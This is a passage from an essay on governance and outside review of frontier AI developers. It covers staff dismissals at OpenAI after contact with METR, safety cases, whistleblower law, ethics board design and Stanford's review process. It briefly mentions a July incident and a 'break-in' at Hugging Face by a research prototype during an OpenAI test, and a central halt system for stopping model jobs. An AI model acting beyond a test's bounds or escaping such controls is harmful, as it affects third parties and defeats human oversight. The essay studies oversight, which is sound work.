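The three former employees also warned in their letter that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety. This could be true even if OpenAI was right to fire them. Colleagues who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell what is safe to say to METR, so the cautious choice is to say less. But the three have a grievance, and a survey of their former colleagues would be better evidence. Another sign will be whether researchers talk to the next investigators as freely as nine of them did last time.

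Working with an outside evaluator can strengthen an employee's position, but it can also put her at risk. Whoever explains the company's systems to the evaluator needs the trust of both. If the company stops trusting her, she loses her job, and the evaluator loses one of the people who could have told it that the data was incomplete.

### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, mostly the company's own leaders decide whether a model is safe enough. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, and company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has to persuade the advisory group, the executives or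 the directors. METR, an outside evaluator, has no formal place in this process.

OpenAI has changed the procedure since the break-in. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is, and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration at that point and said it was still working on a framework.

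By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required two reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by staff and one before release. The first review matters because the main model in the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, applies mainly to models it has deployed to outsiders.

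These changes could give employees more influence. A written safety case gives an engineer a definite claim to dispute, unlike a manager's assurance that somebody has looked into the matter. The benefit depends on whether she can read the document and whether the reviewers must answer her. OpenAI also has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system would have made little difference on 27 June, when the staff on call saw the activity and advised against stopping.

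The board of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has final authority over the company, but some of its directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board, and that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2024 critics complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how secure those powers were.

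Like an ethics board, the trust has members who are supposed to put the public ahead of profit. But it acts mainly by choosing directors and does not review each model, so it is unlikely to take day-to-day decisions away from engineers. It could help engineers indirectly by choosing directors who are more willing to listen to them. An employee who can't tell how easily shareholders could override the trust has less reason to count on that help.

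### What California protects

An employee whose company does not act on an objection may want to raise it with someone outside. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. TensorFeed, an online AI publication, describes it as the first US law on frontier AI safety. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

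The law's special whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model. A company may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting either one. Employees are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

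The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This part of the law would probably not protect a tester who thinks a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice about fasting, because the chatbot would harm them in separate incidents. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking some law or regulation.

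Senate Bill 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. METR is not on that list, so telling METR about a concern would not count as a protected report under these rules, even if the same concern would be protected in a letter to the attorney general. Whether other laws could help Korbak and his colleagues depends on facts that neither side has made public.

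Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules give some safety staff more power than the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed had. They do less to protect the ordinary conversations through which an evaluator learns how a company works, since most of these concern nothing catastrophic or illegal.

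### Staying or leaving

A week after the first news of the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is written as a letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He argues that the companies' safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He also admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asks his readers to consider whether they are doing the same.

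Bengio says he does not judge people who stay, and grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build safer AI. His argument therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a company's argument for staying, though his interest doesn't make it wrong.

He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic after moving there from OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). He described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could, even if they saw a decent chance of disaster. They sound like the developers who told Widder and Nafus that they were responsible only for their own component, but Coxon's colleagues saw the larger danger and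 felt unable to affect it. By his account, that feeling came from the race between companies, not from any outside reviewer.

The case for staying is that insiders can still act on their concerns. Someone on call during a test can stop it, and someone who knows how OpenAI selected its transcripts can tell METR to ask for more. If everyone who worries about safety resigned, the people left to answer METR's questions would be those who worried least. Selective hiring creates the same problem, except that here the worried employees would be removing themselves.

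Staying is worth less to employees whose objections change nothing, and it can have drawbacks, as Korbak and his colleagues found. Staff can also get so used to losing arguments that they stop objecting. Those who resign publicly at least alert outsiders that something may be wrong, though one departure rarely forces a company to act. An employee probably does more good by staying if she can name a recent decision that her objection changed, or something important that outsiders learned because she was free to tell them. If she can't, Bengio's question is fair.

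In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains that he was leaving to join METR because competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little effort on safety. At METR he can criticise companies without worrying that one of them will fire him. But he will depend on the people who stayed, as Wijk and colleagues did. He will also need companies to be willing to let him in, unless a law gives evaluators a right of entry.

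These events don't show whether working with evaluators dulls anyone's ethical judgement, but they do suggest that outside evaluators aren't the ones disempowering employees. METR had no power over OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI could limit METR's questions, decide whether to invite it back, and dismiss the employees who talked to it. An evaluator can help staff who see a danger and can't get their managers to act, but only if the company can't easily stop them from talking to each other.

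## Designing review so that the company still owns its decisions

The rules a company writes before its board first meets partly determine whether the board makes staff more or less careful. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sorts these rules into five choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

Schuett and colleagues focus mainly on how a board could prevent harm to large numbers of people, and they raise the worry about staff only once. If other teams rely on the board's work, those teams "might assess risks less thoroughly", which would be a particular problem if the board has time only for quick checks. This is close to a verbal statement of the break-even condition. They think clear expectations and appropriate incentives could reduce the effect, but they don't say what either would look like.

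### How the five choices affect staff

Supporting a company's risk assessments and reviewing its risk management sound alike, but they leave different work to the team. A board that supports risk assessments might point out hazards the team missed, or try to get past the chatbot's safety filter itself, so the team could reasonably leave some of that work to the board. A board that reviews risk management asks how the team looks for hazards, and the team still has to look. Reviewing methods is therefore less likely to shift responsibility to the board, but it takes a lot of time and a kind of expertise that Schuett and colleagues think most board members lack.

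A board could also interpret the company's ethical principles. One of Google's was "be socially beneficial", and a board might rule that releasing an easily misused model would violate it. Engineers who repeatedly receive such rulings without reasons get little practice in applying the principle themselves, which might lead to deskilling.

An ethics board would do most against disempowerment by serving as a contact point for whistleblowers. If an engineer found a severe flaw and her boss threatened to fire her for mentioning it, she could tell the board, which could tell the company's directors. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest one way that could happen. A company that wants its staff to talk to a board should write down beforehand what they may tell it.

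Legal structure matters mostly for the board's independence. A company can disband an internal board whenever it likes, whereas an external one can have a contract that makes its decisions binding. Even then, the board can't force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues mention a clause that would let the directors overrule the board, but only with the same voting majority that the board had reached. If four of the five outsiders voted to block the chatbot, four-fifths of the directors would have to vote to release it, which would make the release clearly their decision.

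Who sits on the board affects what staff can learn. Some members could act as liaisons and sit in on project meetings, and Microsoft's AETHER committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups. A child psychologist who talks to a chatbot team in the first month of a project can teach it things it wouldn't learn from reading a letter of approval. Liaisons may be reluctant to reject what they helped to plan, so it would be sensible to leave the formal judgement to other members.

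A board gets much of its information from the company, which may leave things out or bury them in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the board get to know a few trusted employees. This would give those employees more influence, if their managers tolerate it.

Some voting rules that look like formalities can affect whether a product goes ahead. If a board of five needs most of its members present to vote, and three are on holiday, it can't decide anything that week. The chatbot then has to wait if the company needs the board's consent, but can go ahead if the company only needs the board not to object.

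### One release under five structures

Suppose the team has found that the chatbot gives careless answers in long conversations, and has put this on page nine of its file.

Under an advisory system, the board might write that the product isn't ready, and the head of product can release it anyway. If the company has a rule like Merck's, she must explain in writing why she is rejecting the advice, which at least makes her address the psychologist's argument. Without such a rule, she can ignore an unfavourable letter and quote a favourable one in a press release.

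A veto and compulsory approval give the board the same power to stop the chatbot, but they differ in what happens when the board does nothing. Under a veto, the chatbot ships unless the board objects by a deadline, so an overworked board lets things through and the team may take its silence for approval. If approval is compulsory, an overworked board delays everything.

A company that updates each of its ten products every three weeks makes about 170 releases a year. If five board members each work two hours a week, they have about 500 hours a year between them, or less than three hours per release for all readers combined. The board members will skim, or the company will exempt minor changes. Somebody at the company then has to decide what counts as minor, and at Meta the product team usually decides whether to ask for human review.

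Neither power lets the board force a release, so the head of product still has to decide for herself whether to release. Compulsory approval makes it more tempting to leave that decision to the board, because she can point to a dated document.

The company can release the chatbot in its own name and have outsiders audit it later by comparing the company's predictions with what happened, as Dawson and colleagues propose for research. Staff then learn whether their predictions were accurate, which they cannot learn from a review before release. But if the auditors come six months after release, the girl will already have been in hospital. An audit on its own suits products whose mistakes are small and easy to undo.

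Under guided review, the team writes its own assessment of who might be harmed and how, what it has done to reduce the risk, and what risk remains. The board asks questions instead of supplying the answers, the team revises, and the head of product signs the final version. This gives staff the most practice, provided they do the thinking themselves. Many don't when the task is a formality. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites studies in which AI researchers skipped the impact statements that conferences asked for, wrote the bare minimum, or focused on the benefits. A team could also have a language model write a fluent assessment in a minute or so. A board can find out fairly quickly whether the team did the thinking by questioning the people named on the document in person, without showing them the questions beforehand.

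| Structure | Who decides on release | Who gives reasons | What staff must practise | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Head of product | The board, and the head of product if the rules require a reply | Weighing an outside opinion | The company ignores the advice or quotes it selectively |
| Veto | Head of product, unless the board objects | The board when it blocks, the head of product when she releases | Anticipating objections | The team takes silence for approval |
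| Compulsory approval | Head of product and the board, who must both agree | The team in its file, the board in its ruling | Preparing a case for outsiders | The team learns which phrases pass, or files pile up |
| Audit afterwards | Head of product | Head of product at release, auditors later | Predicting harm and learning from the result | Someone gets hurt before the audit |
| Guided review | Head of product | The team in its assessment, the head of product when she signs | Finding problems and proposing fixes | The team writes boilerplate |

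A company can combine guided review with a veto, because guided review determines who assesses the product and a veto determines who can stop a launch. For a chatbot that teenagers confide in, it would make sense for the team to write the assessment and for the board to have a veto over a short list of dangers, such as serious physical harm to children. An audit could follow after a month or two. If the board used its veto, it would explain the danger and leave the team to design the fix.

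The assessment should also state its assumptions, for example that the chatbot forgets each conversation when it ends. The team would then know to go back to the board before adding a memory feature, but could correct a spelling mistake without asking.

### Stanford's version of guided review

Stanford University has used something close to guided review for AI research since 2020. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's AI institute must also write a statement of at least a page on the risks their work poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and on what they will do about each risk. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal that the institute wants to fund. Some applicants only get comments, while others have to reply before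 the institute releases the money. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific countermeasures. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. It knew that an oppressive employer or government might use them for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for details, the team explained how it would protect its own data, but not what might happen once someone sold the technology. It finally agreed to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This was a real commitment, although a manufacturer could ignore the papers.

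In that first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones to reply, and in the end supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects and got responses from 23 projects. Of those who responded, 58% (apparently 15 of 26 people, judging from the published percentages) said the review had influenced the design of their research. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the share among such researchers could plausibly be much lower or higher.

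Everyone Bernstein and colleagues surveyed said they would submit a project to the panel again, but 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would submit again only if the university required it. The paper also reports that everyone wanted to keep the process, which is a broader claim than the survey question covered.

In interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects, eight said the process had raised issues that were new to them. Four could name something they had changed, including one who was thinking of rebuilding a project on smart buildings around privacy. Six more were at too early a stage to name a change but expected one, and five said the review had changed nothing. One engineer's team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel. This is close to what Lerner and Tetlock's review of accountability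 would predict for people who expect questions from a well-informed audience.

Some interviewees also seemed to shift responsibility to the panel. Four said that a project's possible harm needed to be weighed against its benefits, and all four expected the panel to do this. One said that investigators are often "not qualified to make that decision". A head of product can't say this about her own product, since weighing harm against benefit is a large part of deciding whether to release it. Another researcher thought the last round of questions was "busy work" that would never change the research design.

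All of this evidence is self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues admit that they don't know how their participants thought about ethics beforehand. Some participants had applied for the grant because it came with an ethics review. Researchers on twelve projects never answered the survey, and they may have liked the process less. The people who designed the review also wrote the evaluation, though they brought in others to do the interviews. Nobody measured whether the projects went on to do less harm.

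On 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised at least one ethical issue that the researchers' statement had not covered. Having to write a statement didn't get researchers to write down every issue, though they may have considered some that they left out. One interviewee complained that the team had already considered most of what the panel suggested.

The same number could provide a simple test of deskilling. If the panel adds less to the applications of researchers seeking a third grant than to those of first-time applicants, the researchers may be learning from the review. If it adds more, they may be relying on it. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme had similar material. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants filled in an ethics checklist on their own proposals before outside experts screened them. With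 little extra work, a company could keep both its staff's list of issues and the reviewers' list for every product.

By November 2024 the Stanford panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) reported these totals to the US National Science Foundation and listed the most common risks as bias (in 80% of projects) and deliberate misuse (61%). The process can therefore handle many proposals, but there was no new survey of its effects. In one encouraging case the submission describes, researchers building a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised, from an example in the instructions, that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger precautions than the researchers had offered, so they consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily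 returned to the panel for more help. This is how guided review should work, though the people who run the process chose the example.

Two differences make it hard to apply these results to a company. The panelists are professors at the same university as the applicants, so the Stanford review tests guided review by colleagues and provides little evidence about review by outsiders. Also, a researcher whom the panel turns down can look for money elsewhere, which a product team with only one employer cannot do.

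The timing should be easier to copy. Stanford can review a project before it starts because researchers need the funding, and Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to some other resource, such as permission to hire. The chatbot team might have to write the first draft of its assessment before it could hire a sixth engineer. The team would then consider teenagers who don't eat while it could still change the design.

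### Do binding decisions take ownership away?

Yoshino and Lemos, the two members of Meta's Oversight Board who want AI companies to set up similar bodies, would go much further than guided review. They want outsiders to make specific decisions that bind the company, and they want the company to respond publicly to the outsiders' other advice. The outsiders would judge the company by standards it can't change when they become inconvenient, such as its own earlier commitments or international human rights law. They would also publish their reasons, control their own membership, and have funding that the company can't take back.

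A company can be bound by outside reviewers and still own its decisions if the reviewers mostly use their power to reject the company's choices. Critics could object that a company which must obey has given up part of its decision, but a power to block releases leaves the company answerable for whatever it does release. A power to order a release, or to dictate a particular safety feature, makes the outsiders partly responsible for the result. Yoshino and Lemos don't draw this distinction, and their own board can order Meta to restore a post as well as to remove one. But as the Trump referral showed, a body with binding power can also judge what the company did and make the company work out the remedy.

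The comparison with social media is limited in ways that have little to do with ownership. A ruling on one Facebook post has almost no effect on Meta, whereas blocking a new model could set its developer back a year against a competitor. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to create a board with binding powers, mainly because they would lose power to it. The timing differs too, since the Oversight Board reviews existing posts, while Yoshino and Lemos want oversight of AI before a catastrophe. Outsiders would have to predict what a model might do, quickly, and largely from the company's own data. Yoshino and Lemos don't explain how outsiders would do this.

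External standards would help with one problem Morley and colleagues describe, which is that developers pick whichever definition of fairness lets their product pass. But human rights law doesn't specify how many long conversations to test, so someone has to turn a child's right to health into a test plan. If the engineers write the plan and outsiders criticise it, the engineers get practice at this work instead of just carrying out someone else's plan, and the company still can't choose the goal.

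Publishing the board's reasons is the easiest part of the proposal to support, because staff at other companies could learn from them too. Some opinions would need redactions, since a full account of how a model could help make a weapon would itself be dangerous.

Yoshino and Lemos also discuss Anthropic, where directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust now hold a majority on the board. They welcome this, but complain that the trustees serve for only one year. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, their colleague Nossel calls for outside supervision of the 80-page document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. Yoshino and Lemos repeat her complaint that the document has no provision for enforcement.

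The trust avoids the ownership problem because the directors it chooses are part of the company. But it can't replace outside review, since those directors see the company from within and depend on its executives for information, much as an internal ethics board does.

Oversight Board members have an interest in this debate because their board depends on one company for its money and could use more clients or imitators. The board is now campaigning for independent oversight of AI, including in its open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). To reduce the dependence on one company, an article in Just Security suggests that companies whose products place burdens on society pay into a common fund, like the funds that helped extend internet access. No single company could then threaten a board by withholding its share, though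 the industry as a whole still might.

### How law can move liability or keep it in place

A legislature can decide who has to pay for the girl's illness, though no statute can settle whether the head of product deserves blame for it. Who has to pay affects how seriously a company takes its reviewers, and two recent American proposals would have opposite effects.

Under Senate Bill 813, a California proposal from 2025, state-approved private bodies would certify AI products. A developer with a certificate would gain some legal protection against later injury lawsuits. This would give companies a reason to submit to outside review without the state forcing them, but they might aim for the certificate instead of safety. Certifiers competing for customers would also have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2007.

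The effect of certification depends on how strong the protection is. Suppose the girl's parents sue, and the company produces its certificate. If certification is a complete defence, they lose, even if they can prove the team knew about the careless answers. This would come close to a real transfer of legal responsibility, and the girl's family would bear the loss. If certification only creates a presumption that the company took reasonable care, the parents can rebut it with the finding on page nine. A legislature could also withdraw the protection from any company that hid evidence from its certifier or changed the product afterwards.

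Page nine also creates a problem for guided review. A frank written assessment can become evidence against the company that wrote it, so lawyers may advise the team to write less. Courts could counter this by treating a missing or evasive assessment as worse for the company than an honest one that proved wrong.

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies but still make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). On 4 December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. No major federal bill on frontier AI had become law by then.

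This combination fits the argument for company ownership fairly well, because the evaluators would see what is going on and the company would still pay if its model did damage. A company in trouble would no doubt point out that government evaluators had been in the building and raised no objection, so the final text should state that their silence is not approval. The liability rule fits a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. It may not help the girl with the eating disorder, because she was using the chatbot herself and a court might not consider her a third party.

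Having evaluators inside a company could also encourage staff to rely on them instead of thinking for themselves. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks that companies neither own evaluators nor pay them according to what they find. It also asks that evaluators be free to report where their conclusions differ from those of the company's employees. This might help to prevent such reliance, because employees would need to reach conclusions of their own. If the company had to record its staff's judgement before the evaluators gave theirs, both groups would have to do their own checking, and readers could compare the two judgements to see what each group had missed.

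Someone also has to decide what counts as safe enough. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Government standards would stop companies from setting their own, but a minimum can lead people to do less, as it did in Kosfeld and Falk's experiment. Liability can counteract this if companies that meet the standard can still be held liable. A company that has run the required 200 test conversations but suspects that another would go badly then has a financial reason to run it.
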